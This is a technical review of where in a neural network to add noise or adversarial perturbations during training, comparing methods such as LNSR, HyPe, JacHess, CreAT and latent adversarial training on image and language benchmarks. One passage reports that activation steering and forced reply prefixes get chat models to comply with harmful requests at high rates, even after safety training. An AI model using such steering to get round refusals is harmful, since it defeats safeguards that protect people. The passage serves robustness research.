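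$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so by the product bound the network could stretch a change by up to a factor of 4. It actually shrinks every change to a fifth, because one matrix shrinks to a tenth whatever the other doubles. The input (1, 1) gives the hidden vector (2, 0.1), whose length is about 2. Noise of 5% of that length, the level Hua and colleagues used in BERT, is 0.1. If all of it is added to the second hidden number, the second output doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas 5% noise at the input moves the output by only 5%.

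A network can be smooth from input to output without being smooth at every layer. If it has rectifiers between its layers, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can change the smoothness of the individual layers without changing the network's outputs.

A network is smooth if all its layers are, because its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs. But a network can also be smooth when some of its layers are not. It is therefore mathematically false that a network can withstand small input changes only if every layer is smooth, which is the strong form of the all-layer claim.

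Requiring every layer to be smooth can rule out a function that is smooth from input to output. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a rectifier network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The weights into the two units and the weights that add their outputs each have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that rectifier networks cannot compute |x| when their layer-by-layer bound is limited to 1.

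Limiting only the first layer doesn't work either. With the first weight fixed at 0.1, training can still raise the second from 10 to 1,000, and the network then computes y = 100x. Limiting the size of the embedding table has the same weakness. An input-to-output penalty avoids this problem because it depends on the product of the weights.

### How far the product bound overshoots

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product bound is in trained networks. Computing the true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so they bounded it from above by the product of the layers' constants and from below by the largest Jacobian norm at any training example.

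In a small rectifier network that sorts 45 points on a square into three classes, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant was 136 and the upper bound was 389. The largest Jacobian norm among a million points sampled across the square was 144, so the lower bound was much closer to the true value. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, which is a factor of about six per layer if spread evenly.

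The bound is loose partly because layers can stretch different directions, as the two matrices above do. It also takes the worst possible input for each layer separately, even though there may be no image that is the worst for all of them.

The lower bound on the network's maximum steepness could be too low if the network is much steeper between training images than at them. To check, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms in a smaller ResNet and blended them into a million new ones. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly. A steeper point may still exist, but these checks suggest that the upper bound is far above the true maximum.

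The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to how smoothness changes. In a network with one hidden layer of 65,536 units, the lower bound rose 40-fold during ordinary training while the upper bound rose only 10-fold. For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could report only a lower bound, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

These results support regularising at the input in one respect, because they show that a network can be far smoother than its layer constants suggest. This is also why a certified radius calculated from an ordinary network's layers is too small to be useful. The results don't show whether roughness inside a network does any harm, which depends on where the network is used and who can disturb it.

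### What smoother inner layers could still add

A penalty on the response from input to output acts only near the points where training computes it. Consider a network with two hidden rectifiers:

$$y=10\max(0,x)-10\max(0,x-1).$$

For any x above 1, the slopes of the two terms cancel and y stays at 10. If every training example lies well above 1, a penalty on the output's response to small input changes is zero, yet the slope at a new input of 0.5 is 10. Adding noise to the hidden units during training would reveal the problem, because shifting the first unit by 0.1 at x = 2 moves the output by 1. Stability to hidden noise can therefore extend to inputs unlike any in the training set.

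Where the noise enters matters here. A method that perturbs only the input and measures the change at every layer, as JacHess and the main version of LNSR do, would detect no large change, because each hidden unit has a slope of 1 and the output doesn't move.

Hidden-layer penalties also produce stronger gradients in the layers that need them. In the network with weights a = 0.1 and b = 10, the input-to-output penalty for noise of 0.1 is (0.1ab)². Its derivative is 0.2 with respect to a, which is already small, but only 0.002 with respect to b, which does the stretching. A penalty on noise at the hidden number, (0.1b)², has a derivative of 0.2 with respect to b. Backpropagation from an output penalty reaches every layer, but the size of the gradient at each layer depends on the other layers.

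Some changes in the world are also large in pixels but moderate in a hidden layer, so a ball around a hidden representation might include them even though a small ball around the input does not. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this idea on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned the network for one epoch with adversarial perturbations of either the image or the representation after the last residual block, then tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

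Perturbing the hidden representation gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than perturbing the image. The improvement was 68% greater, measured by the area under the trade-off curve between the two accuracies. In one case, adversarial training on the image made the network less robust to new attacks. This is good evidence for perturbing a hidden layer, though the method perturbed only one late layer.

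### Fragile hidden layers in robust image classifiers

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, tested whether robustness at the input extends to the hidden layers. They took image classifiers trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and split each one at a hidden layer. The lower part, hᵢ, turns the image into a representation, and the upper part turns the representation into a label. They then attacked only the upper part by running projected gradient descent on the representation.

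A hidden layer has no natural equivalent of "8 brightness levels", so they needed a rule for the size of the perturbation. They measured how far adversarial images move each layer and set the limit in proportion:

$$\varepsilon_i\;\propto\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\big\|h_i(x)-h_i(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|_\infty.$$

The norm is the largest change in any single number of the representation.

The upper parts were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the image. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues also estimated how steep each part was around the test images. Adversarial training made the whole network less steep than ordinary training did, but it did not consistently do the same for the upper parts. The network became robust at its input without becoming smooth throughout, which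 the chain rule allows.

They then fine-tuned the classifiers on both kinds of attack at once, a method they call latent adversarial training:

$$\omega\,L(\text{attacked image})+(1-\omega)\,L(\text{attacked representation}).$$

The best value of ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the hidden attack four-fifths of the weight. Fine-tuning lasted between one and five passes through the data. One control continued ordinary adversarial training, and another added random noise to the hidden layer.

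The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the image. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or up to 0.3 of its range on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy (%): more adversarial training | Random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training | Clean accuracy (%): more adversarial training | Latent adversarial training |
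|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| SVHN | 53.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| MNIST | 92.9 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Latent adversarial training raised robust accuracy by four to seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room for improvement. Random noise in the same layer did almost nothing, so the gain depended on searching for the worst-case perturbation. The figures are for whichever hidden layer worked best on each dataset, so they slightly overstate the gain. But on CIFAR-10, picking one of four layers at random at each step worked about as well (53.5%).

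The attack in that table was weaker than it looked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on about 50 published defences. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 53.04% to 49.12%, still about five points above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model.

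But a model from Engstrom and colleagues, with only ordinary adversarial training, scored 49.25%. Croce and Hein didn't test Kumari and colleagues' own fine-tuned control, so nobody knows how much of the seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 would survive a stronger attack. The experiment suggests that training a hidden layer helps somewhat, but ordinary adversarial training can reach the same level.

In the same paper, Kumari and colleagues also built an attack designed to exploit fragile hidden layers. If those layers gave an attacker an easier way in, this attack should beat an ordinary one. It finds a harmful perturbation of the hidden representation, searches for an allowed change to the image that comes as close as possible to producing it, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under ten steps of ordinary projected gradient descent. The new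 attack was marginally stronger on CIFAR-100 and nearly two points stronger on MNIST. An attacker who could change only the pixels seems to have been unable to exploit most of the weakness in the hidden layers.

### Hidden states that no input produces

The rule for the size of the hidden attack helps explain this, because it lets every number in the representation move, in any combination, about as far as a real attack moves the most affected number. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network expands the 3,072 numbers of an image to 163,840 in its first wide layers. Small pixel changes can move that representation in at most 3,072 independent directions, fewer than 2% of those available to an attack on the representation itself. In the two-matrix example, the input must change by a length of 1 to produce the hidden noise of 0.1 that doubled one of the outputs.

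The gap between hidden states and inputs is even wider in language models. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden representations to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests. They prove that almost surely no prompt produces the steered state.

A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, and each prompt puts a given layer in one particular state. A steered state matches the natural state of some other prompt only if the squared distance between the two is zero. That distance is an analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector, which means it equals its Taylor series around every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero. The result also covers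 trained models and steering vectors that researchers compute from the model's own activations, as they usually do.

However, a state that no prompt produces exactly may lie very close to one that some prompt does produce, and robustness depends on how close they are. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work, but their experiments on three small chat models suggest that steered states are not close to states that prompts produce. At each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary. This search recovered the original prompt exactly from natural states, but steered states stayed far from the state of any token. The nearest token was usually the one already in the prompt, which produces the unsteered behaviour.

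The same objection applies to perturbed input embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that an adversary with free choice of embeddings can produce any hidden state in a transformer of the common type that normalises the input to each layer. In this design a layer computes

$$g(x)=F(\mathrm{LN}(x))+x,$$

where LN is layer normalisation. The normalised vector has bounded length, so F(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M. To reach a target y, the adversary needs an x that satisfies x = y − F(LN(x)). The right-hand side sends every point in a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 to another point in that ball. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the x the adversary needs. Repeating the step for each layer leads back to the embeddings.

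The embeddings that the proof supplies may be far from those of real words or from those of the text under attack. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to attacks made of tokens. The theorem also doesn't show that embedding changes as small as those used in CAT or SMART can reach every nearby hidden state.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that images are also finite in number, because each pixel takes one of 256 levels per colour. This restricts an attacker far less than the finite number of texts does. Changing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels gives as many as 17³⁰⁷² variants, roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. An attacker on images is limited by the directions in which pixel changes can move the hidden activations, and by how far they can move them.

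A language model can also be robust to attacks through text but vulnerable to changes in its activations. Mishra and colleagues tried two ways of getting chat models to comply with 572 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here" succeeded 92.8% of the time, and steering, which edits the activations, succeeded 99% of the time. On a version of the same model after latent adversarial training, the forced word never worked, but steering still worked 91% of the time. That remaining weakness matters a great deal if anyone can download the weights and edit the activations, but much less if users can only send text.

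### Which layers are most sensitive to noise

If a network amplifies disturbances as they travel, protecting the early layers matters most. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that in networks with large enough random weights, a perturbation at one layer grows exponentially with the number of layers that follow. They also added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Noise of size 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 70 points in the first layer and by barely 2 in the fifth.

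Attacks on images show a similar build-up. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) examined two undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. They projected each layer's representations onto a two-dimensional map and counted how often an attacked image stayed closer to its clean original than the original was to any image of another class. Nearly all did in the first layers, but in the larger, 28-layer network almost none did by the last group of blocks. The exact layer at which the images separate means little, because the maps distort distances and the result did not reappear when the researchers retrained the networks.

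Kumari and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their classifiers were generally more fragile to attacks at deeper layers. The results probably differ because Raghu and colleagues used the same amount of noise at every layer, whereas Kumari and colleagues allowed more at layers whose activations real attacks had shifted further.

Noise does not always grow exponentially either. In BERT, it shrank in the lower layers and grew only in some of the upper ones. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, reduces the growth in image networks, and BERT normalises its layers in a related way. Where the lower layers already damp noise, a penalty can do more in the upper layers.

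## Whether regularising more layers beats the input alone on accuracy and random noise

Only experiments can settle whether smoothing a network's hidden layers makes the trained model more accurate or more robust to random noise. A fair experiment changes one thing at a time, but few published comparisons do. The things to vary are where the perturbation enters the network, where training penalises the resulting change, and what training compares the perturbed result with.

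*Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization* (Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi, 2021) introduced RAPT, which adds random noise to the output of one hidden layer, chosen at random from the first three for each batch. *HyPe* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adds random noise to the input of every layer and otherwise trains as usual. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CreAT, which searches for a harmful change to the embeddings, as FreeLB does, but aims the search partly at the last hidden representation.

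| Method | Perturbation site | Penalty site | Perturbed result compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | embeddings, worst case | output | correct label |
| SMART | embeddings, worst case | output | clean output |
| R3F | embeddings, random | output | clean output |
| RAPT | one of layers 1 to 3, random | output | clean output |
| HyPe | every layer, random | output | correct label |
| AMO | every layer, worst case | output | correct label |
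| CreAT | embeddings, worst case for output and last hidden layer | output | correct label |
| LNSR | embeddings, random | every layer | clean representations |
| JacHess | embeddings, through derivatives | every layer | nothing (it shrinks the derivatives) |

RAPT differs from R3F almost only in where it adds noise, so comparing them tests whether noise helps more inside the network than at the input. LNSR differs from R3F mainly in where it applies its penalty, but Hua and colleagues did not use R3F as a baseline.

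### Noise at the embeddings or in the hidden layers

Pereira and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks with five random seeds, penalising the divergence between predictions made with and without noise. They added the noise to the embeddings in one version and at a random layer from 1 to 3 in the other. The table gives average scores on development data, which researchers use to choose settings, and on test data, whose labels only the GLUE server holds.

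| Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| SMART | 84.9 | 81.6 |
| Noise at the embeddings | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| Noise at a random layer, one noise size for all tasks | 85.1 | 81.7 |
| Noise at a random layer, best noise size | 85.1 | 81.8 |

The hidden-layer version leads the embedding version by 0.2 points on development data and trails it by 0.1 on test data. Most of its lead came from the two smallest tasks, RTE and MRPC, where it got about three more examples right on each, out of 276 and 408 respectively. That advantage disappeared on the test data. Pereira and colleagues also chose the range of layers using development scores, which favours the hidden-layer version on that data. They credit RAPT with the best average on both sets, 85.1 and 81.9, but the hidden-layer version scored the first and the embedding version the second.

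In a similar test on larger models, Yuan and colleagues changed R3F to add noise at every layer instead of only at the embeddings, keeping the penalty on the output. The average score over RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B (a sentence-similarity task) rose slightly, from 80.5 to 80.8 for BERT-large and from 83.9 to 84.8 for RoBERTa-large. The largest single gain was 1.8 points, for RoBERTa on RTE. With three seeds and standard deviations of about 1.7 for each method, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4, so the gain could be due to chance.

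Yuan and colleagues also varied how many of BERT-large's 24 layers received noise in plain HyPe, which does not penalise the change in the output.

| Layers with noise | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 79.2 |
| lowest 6 | 79.5 |
| highest 6 | 79.9 |
| lowest 12 | 79.9 |
| highest 12 | 80.2 |
| all 24 | 80.5 |

Adding noise to more layers looks better, but the advantage of all 24 layers over the highest 12 depends on CoLA, where the scores were 66.3 and 64.4 and individual seeds varied by about 1.9 points. On RTE and MRPC, adding noise to only the highest 12 did slightly better. The table has no row for noise at the embeddings alone.

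HyPe probably does not work by smoothing. In Bishop's formula, the effect of noise on the loss is proportional to the noise's variance, so making the standard deviation a thousand times larger should make the effect a million times larger. Yet when Yuan and colleagues raised the standard deviation from the 0.00001 used in these runs to 0.01, the average stayed between 80.0 and 80.5.

Part of HyPe's gain may come from turning off dropout, which randomly drops 10% of hidden values in the ordinary baseline. With dropout on, HyPe's average falls from 80.8 to 79.9, which cuts its lead over ordinary fine-tuning by about half. A run with neither dropout nor noise would show how much the noise contributes, but the comparison doesn't include one.

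HyPe's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, whatever its cause, also appears on test data. RoBERTa-large's average on the GLUE test set rose from 84.9 to 85.7 with normally distributed noise and to 86.0 with uniform noise. The gain was largest when there was little training data. With 1,000 training examples per task, the development average rose from 73.0 to about 80.5, though some of the ordinary runs seem to have collapsed, since their MNLI scores varied by about 12 points between seeds. On four large GLUE datasets, the gain was only about 0.2 points.

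HyPe does not consistently beat regularising at the input. On BERT-large it scored 80.8, while R3F, which perturbs only the embeddings, scored 80.5. On RoBERTa-large, HyPe scored 83.7 and R3F scored 83.9.

### Penalties at the output or at every layer

Jukić and Šnajder ran the best test of where to apply the penalty, comparing JacHess's layer weightings with a penalty on the output alone. The table gives average scores on GLUE development data over five seeds, multiplied by 100. OPT is a family of language models from Meta, tested here in three sizes.

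| Model | No penalty | Output only | Every layer, equal weights | Every layer, smoother layers weighted more | Every layer, rougher layers weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 80.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 81.9 |

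The equal-weight version scores 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than the output-only version, but the weights matter more than the number of layers. Weighting the rougher layers more heavily makes every model worse than it is with no penalty, by 4.9 points on Llama 2.

The output-only version may be a weak baseline, since on BERT it does worse than no penalty. Cross-Hölder regularisation, an earlier method that also penalises the output's Jacobian and Hessian, reached 76.2 on BERT. Compared with the better of these two output-only methods on each model, the equal-weight version has a smaller lead of 0.8 to 1.7 points. This is the strongest evidence so far that penalising the inner layers helps.

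All the penalties in that table also used 1,000 extra unlabelled texts. When Jukić and Šnajder applied JacHess only to the labelled training examples, Llama 2 scored 87.6, a gain of 0.8 points instead of 2.7. JacHess, which regularises every layer, still beat Cross-Hölder regularisation on the same examples by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Further pre-training on unlabelled text, with no smoothness penalty, brought Llama 2 to 87.5. Much of JacHess's gain in the table therefore depends on the extra text.

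Another experiment separates slopes from curvature by dropping the Hessian term from JacHess, so that it penalises only slopes, at every layer. The table compares this version with an earlier method that penalises only the slopes of the output. Both used the unlabelled texts.

| Model | Slopes of the output | Slopes of every layer | Slopes and curvature of every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.3 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
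| OPT-125M | 70.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.0 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.3 | 87.3 | 89.5 |

When it penalises only slopes, the every-layer penalty is ahead of the input-only penalty on two models and behind on three. It has an advantage only when it also penalises curvature. This makes JacHess harder to use as support for LNSR, which mostly penalises slopes when the noise is small.

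### How far LNSR's lead holds up

Hua and colleagues compared their method, LNSR, with SMART and FreeLB, which penalise only the output. They fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with 25 seeds per method. The table gives mean accuracy on RTE.

| Method | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.13 | 80.99 |
| Random noise, no penalty | 70.62 | not reported |
| FreeLB | 71.87 | 82.85 |
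| SMART | 72.23 | 82.40 |
| LNSR | 73.31 | 81.48 |
| In-manifold LNSR | 74.33 | 82.92 |

On BERT, LNSR beats ordinary fine-tuning by 3.2 points and SMART by 1.1. The standard deviations over seeds were 1.55 for LNSR and 2.41 for SMART, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.55² + 2.41²)/5, or about 0.57. The lead over SMART is therefore plausible but uncertain. On CoLA and STS-B, LNSR, SMART and FreeLB score within 0.3 points of one another. On RoBERTa, standard LNSR scores below both FreeLB and SMART on RTE.

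These results can't isolate the effect of penalising more layers. SMART and LNSR measure the change in different places, but they also pick the perturbation differently, and SMART penalises drift from earlier versions of the model. The run with noise but no penalty removes the output penalty as well as the inner-layer ones. To isolate the effect, Hua and colleagues would have needed a run with random noise at the embeddings and a penalty on the output alone.

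The closest thing to a direct comparison is a table in which Yuan and colleagues set LNSR's published scores beside their own runs of R3F. On RTE, R3F scored 74.73 and LNSR scored 73.31. But ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.24 in Yuan and colleagues' set-up and 70.13 in Hua and colleagues', so R3F gained 2.5 points over its baseline and LNSR gained 3.2.

Hua and colleagues' baseline may have been weak. Their 2021 experiments used the optimiser Adam without bias correction, which adjusts for Adam's running averages starting at zero. Their paper cites researchers who recommend this correction to stabilise fine-tuning on small datasets. When the ordinary runs are unstable, a regulariser has more room to improve on them.

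The type of noise mattered about as much as the layer-wise penalty. On RTE, BERT scored 73.14 when trained with noise along the directions of neighbouring word embeddings and no penalty. This is close to the 73.31 from standard LNSR, which uses ordinary noise and penalises every layer. Combining the penalty with noise along neighbouring embeddings raised the score to 74.33.

In-manifold LNSR's lead on RoBERTa is less reliable, because two tables in the same paper report different scores for it. The main table lists 82.92 on RTE and 90.25 on MRPC. The table that varies the noise size lists 82.10 and 88.64 for what should be the same settings, both below FreeLB's 82.85 and 89.67.

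LNSR narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy. On RTE it lowered training accuracy from 95.9% to 90.7% and raised validation accuracy from 70.1% to 73.3%. But a simpler method, which only pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values, did about as well on SQuAD. It got 86.87% of answers exactly right with BERT, against 86.88% for LNSR, and 88.86% with RoBERTa, against 88.71%.

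LNSR and SMART also score about the same when the questions come from unfamiliar sources. Hua and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and tested it on six other question-answering datasets, including ones about film plots and biomedical texts. The average scores were 62.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, 63.6 for SMART and 63.5 for LNSR.

### Aiming an embedding perturbation at the deeper layers

CreAT involves the deep layers without perturbing or penalising them directly. It looks for the embedding change

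$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;D\big[y,\,p(x+\delta)\big]-\tau\,S\big[h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big].$$

D measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, h is the last hidden representation, and S is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The search favours changes that both move the prediction away from the correct label and change the direction of the hidden representation. With τ = 0, the method is plain adversarial training on the embeddings. In both cases the model then trains on the correct label, half on clean and half on perturbed text, so the two differ only in the search objective.

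Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base five times per method. The change of aim made almost no difference on MNLI, where plain adversarial training scored 85.2% and CreAT 85.3%. Across five other tasks involving names, dialogue, commonsense and reading comprehension, the average score was 56.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, 55.5 for plain adversarial training, 56.2 for SMART and 58.3 for CreAT. The paper reports an average of 56.4 for FreeLB, but FreeLB's five scores average 56.0.

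Wu and colleagues traced the difference to how much each attack disturbs the encoder, the stack of layers below the final classifier. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense task, the plain attack raised the loss greatly but rotated the last hidden representation no more than random noise did. Training on this attack made the model 3.4 points less accurate. On MNLI, where adversarial training helped, the plain attack did disturb the encoder. The two attacks had similar effects on BERT-base's 12 layers except in layers 10 to 12.

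Targeting the hidden representation alone doesn't work well on every task. The table shows the results when Wu and colleagues removed either part of the search objective. DREAM tests understanding of dialogues, and AlphaNLI tests the ability to choose the most plausible explanation of an event.

| Aim of the perturbation | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
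| None (random noise) | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Output only | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Hidden representation only | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Both | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

This supports a weaker version of the all-layer case. Disturbing the deep layers during training seems to help on some tasks, but perturbing only the embeddings can disturb those layers too. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues limited the perturbation's total length to 0.1 for all the adversarial methods. For a text of 128 tokens, that allows an average change per embedding value about thirty times SMART's original limit. They also found that FreeLB scored 36.6 or 39.8 on HellaSWAG depending on its step size, a 3.2-point difference that is larger than CreAT's average gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

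### Random noise and missing words

JacHess is the only layer-wise method here with direct tests of noise resilience. It stayed more accurate than both ordinary fine-tuning and Cross-Hölder regularisation as the noise in the embeddings grew. However, a model that is more accurate on clean text will often remain more accurate on noisy text, even if noise lowers its accuracy just as much.

In Jukić and Šnajder's test, which replaced 20% of tokens with placeholders, Llama 2 scored 82.9 after JacHess, 79.6 after Cross-Hölder regularisation and 78.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many points scores fell from clean text to text with 20% of tokens replaced, for versions that used the unlabelled texts.

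| Model | No penalty | Slopes of the output | Slopes and curvature of the output | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| OPT-125M | 8.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

On the two small models, accuracy falls much less with JacHess as corruption increases. On the two large ones, it falls least with the simple penalty on the output's slopes, and on OPT-6.7B it falls as much with JacHess as with no penalty. JacHess is still the most accurate method at every level of corruption, but on the large models that is because it is more accurate before corruption.

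JacHess has a clearer lead in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Jukić and Šnajder measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Llama 2 scored 0.167 without a penalty, 0.163 with Cross-Hölder regularisation and 0.089 with JacHess. JacHess also did best on five of six tests in which they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another from a different source.

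### Seeds, small test sets and tuning

Running many seeds averages out the randomness of training, but not the sampling error from a small validation set. RTE has 276 validation examples, so at 70% accuracy this error is √(0.7 × 0.3/276), or about 2.8 points. Comparing two methods on the same examples cancels only part of it. Hua and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for LNSR's gain on RTE, so random restarts are very unlikely to have produced the gain, but it may not be as large on another set of sentences.

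Choosing settings on the same examples that produce the reported score adds to the problem. If five settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random error, the best score will be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value. BERT-large's scores on RTE vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.84, so an average over five seeds has a standard error of 0.82. Picking the best of five settings would therefore add about one point by chance. Pereira and colleagues tried five noise sizes, and their hidden-layer version led by 1.1 points on RTE's development data.

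Layer-wise methods usually have more settings to choose, and so more chances of a lucky result. Hua and colleagues chose the penalty weights and the size of the in-manifold noise separately for different tasks. Yuan and colleagues' headline score for HyPe uses the better of two noise sizes on each task. Jukić and Šnajder report only development scores and capped the larger training sets at 10,000 examples. BERT reaches about 84% on MNLI with all 393,000 examples but only 70% in their experiments, so their results describe models with a strong tendency to overfit.

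### Larger language models

Recent work on larger models still adds noise but seldom compares where to add it. According to *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), NEFTune adds uniform random noise to the input embeddings while a model learns to follow instructions. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval from 29.79% to 64.69%. This gain can't be compared with the much smaller ones on GLUE, because AlpacaEval measures which answers an automated judge prefers. The paper adds noise only at the embeddings of its own 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't compare them with hidden layers.

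*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to hidden layers chosen by their signal-to-noise ratio, where a low ratio marks weaker activations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Mistral-7B scored 45.84 with noise in the three lowest-ratio layers and 44.34 without noise. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its best score was 14.42, against 11.46 without noise, but this required noise a hundredth as large in twelve layers. A smaller Llama model did best at mathematics with noise in the highest-ratio layers. Since the best layers and noise sizes change with the model and the benchmark, these gains carry the same risk of lucky selection as the GLUE results.

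Some papers directly compare places to add noise, but for purposes other than robustness. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems and adds noise to make it explore different solutions. The researchers tried the noise at the embeddings, at the final hidden layer and on the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. On validation problems, only noise on the five highest logits gave similar learning to noise at the embeddings, although the test scores were less clear-cut. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (2026) adds noise at the embeddings, inside attention or after each block, but only while an already trained model writes stories, to make them more varied. It also describes a 2024 method that adds noise to the early hidden layers during fine-tuning to produce more varied paraphrases of the training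 examples. All these methods use noise to change what the model produces, whereas a smoothness penalty trains the model to ignore it.

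## Whether regularising more layers helps against worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training on the input already protects a network against some worst-case perturbations. To show that regularising hidden layers helps further, a method has to outperform input adversarial training, not just ordinary training, under attacks on the input, since most attackers can't change anything else.

### Hidden perturbations in image classifiers

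Wei and Ma tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding all-layer margin optimisation (AMO) to Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. They trained two sizes of WideResNet, a widely used image classifier, and attacked each image with 50 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starting points, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. AMO lowered robust error, the share of images misclassified under attack, from 48.75% to 45.94% on the smaller network and from 45.47% to 42.38% on the larger one.

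Each figure is the best validation result from a single training run. If Wei and Ma scored all 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain gains of about 3 points. But the effect of the random seed on these gains is unknown without repeated runs.

The smaller network gives the fairer comparison because both methods used the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. On the larger network, the hidden perturbations took up so much memory that Wei and Ma halved the batch size for AMO, and they also tuned its learning rate and weight decay. The printed learning rate of 0.707 is probably a misprint for 0.0707. They wanted to keep the random variation in each update the same, which with half the batch size means dividing the baseline's rate of 0.1 by √2.

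The absolute figures are probably too high for both methods. Kumari and colleagues' classifier lost four points when Croce and Hein attacked it with AutoAttack instead of projected gradient descent, and Wei and Ma used only projected gradient descent.

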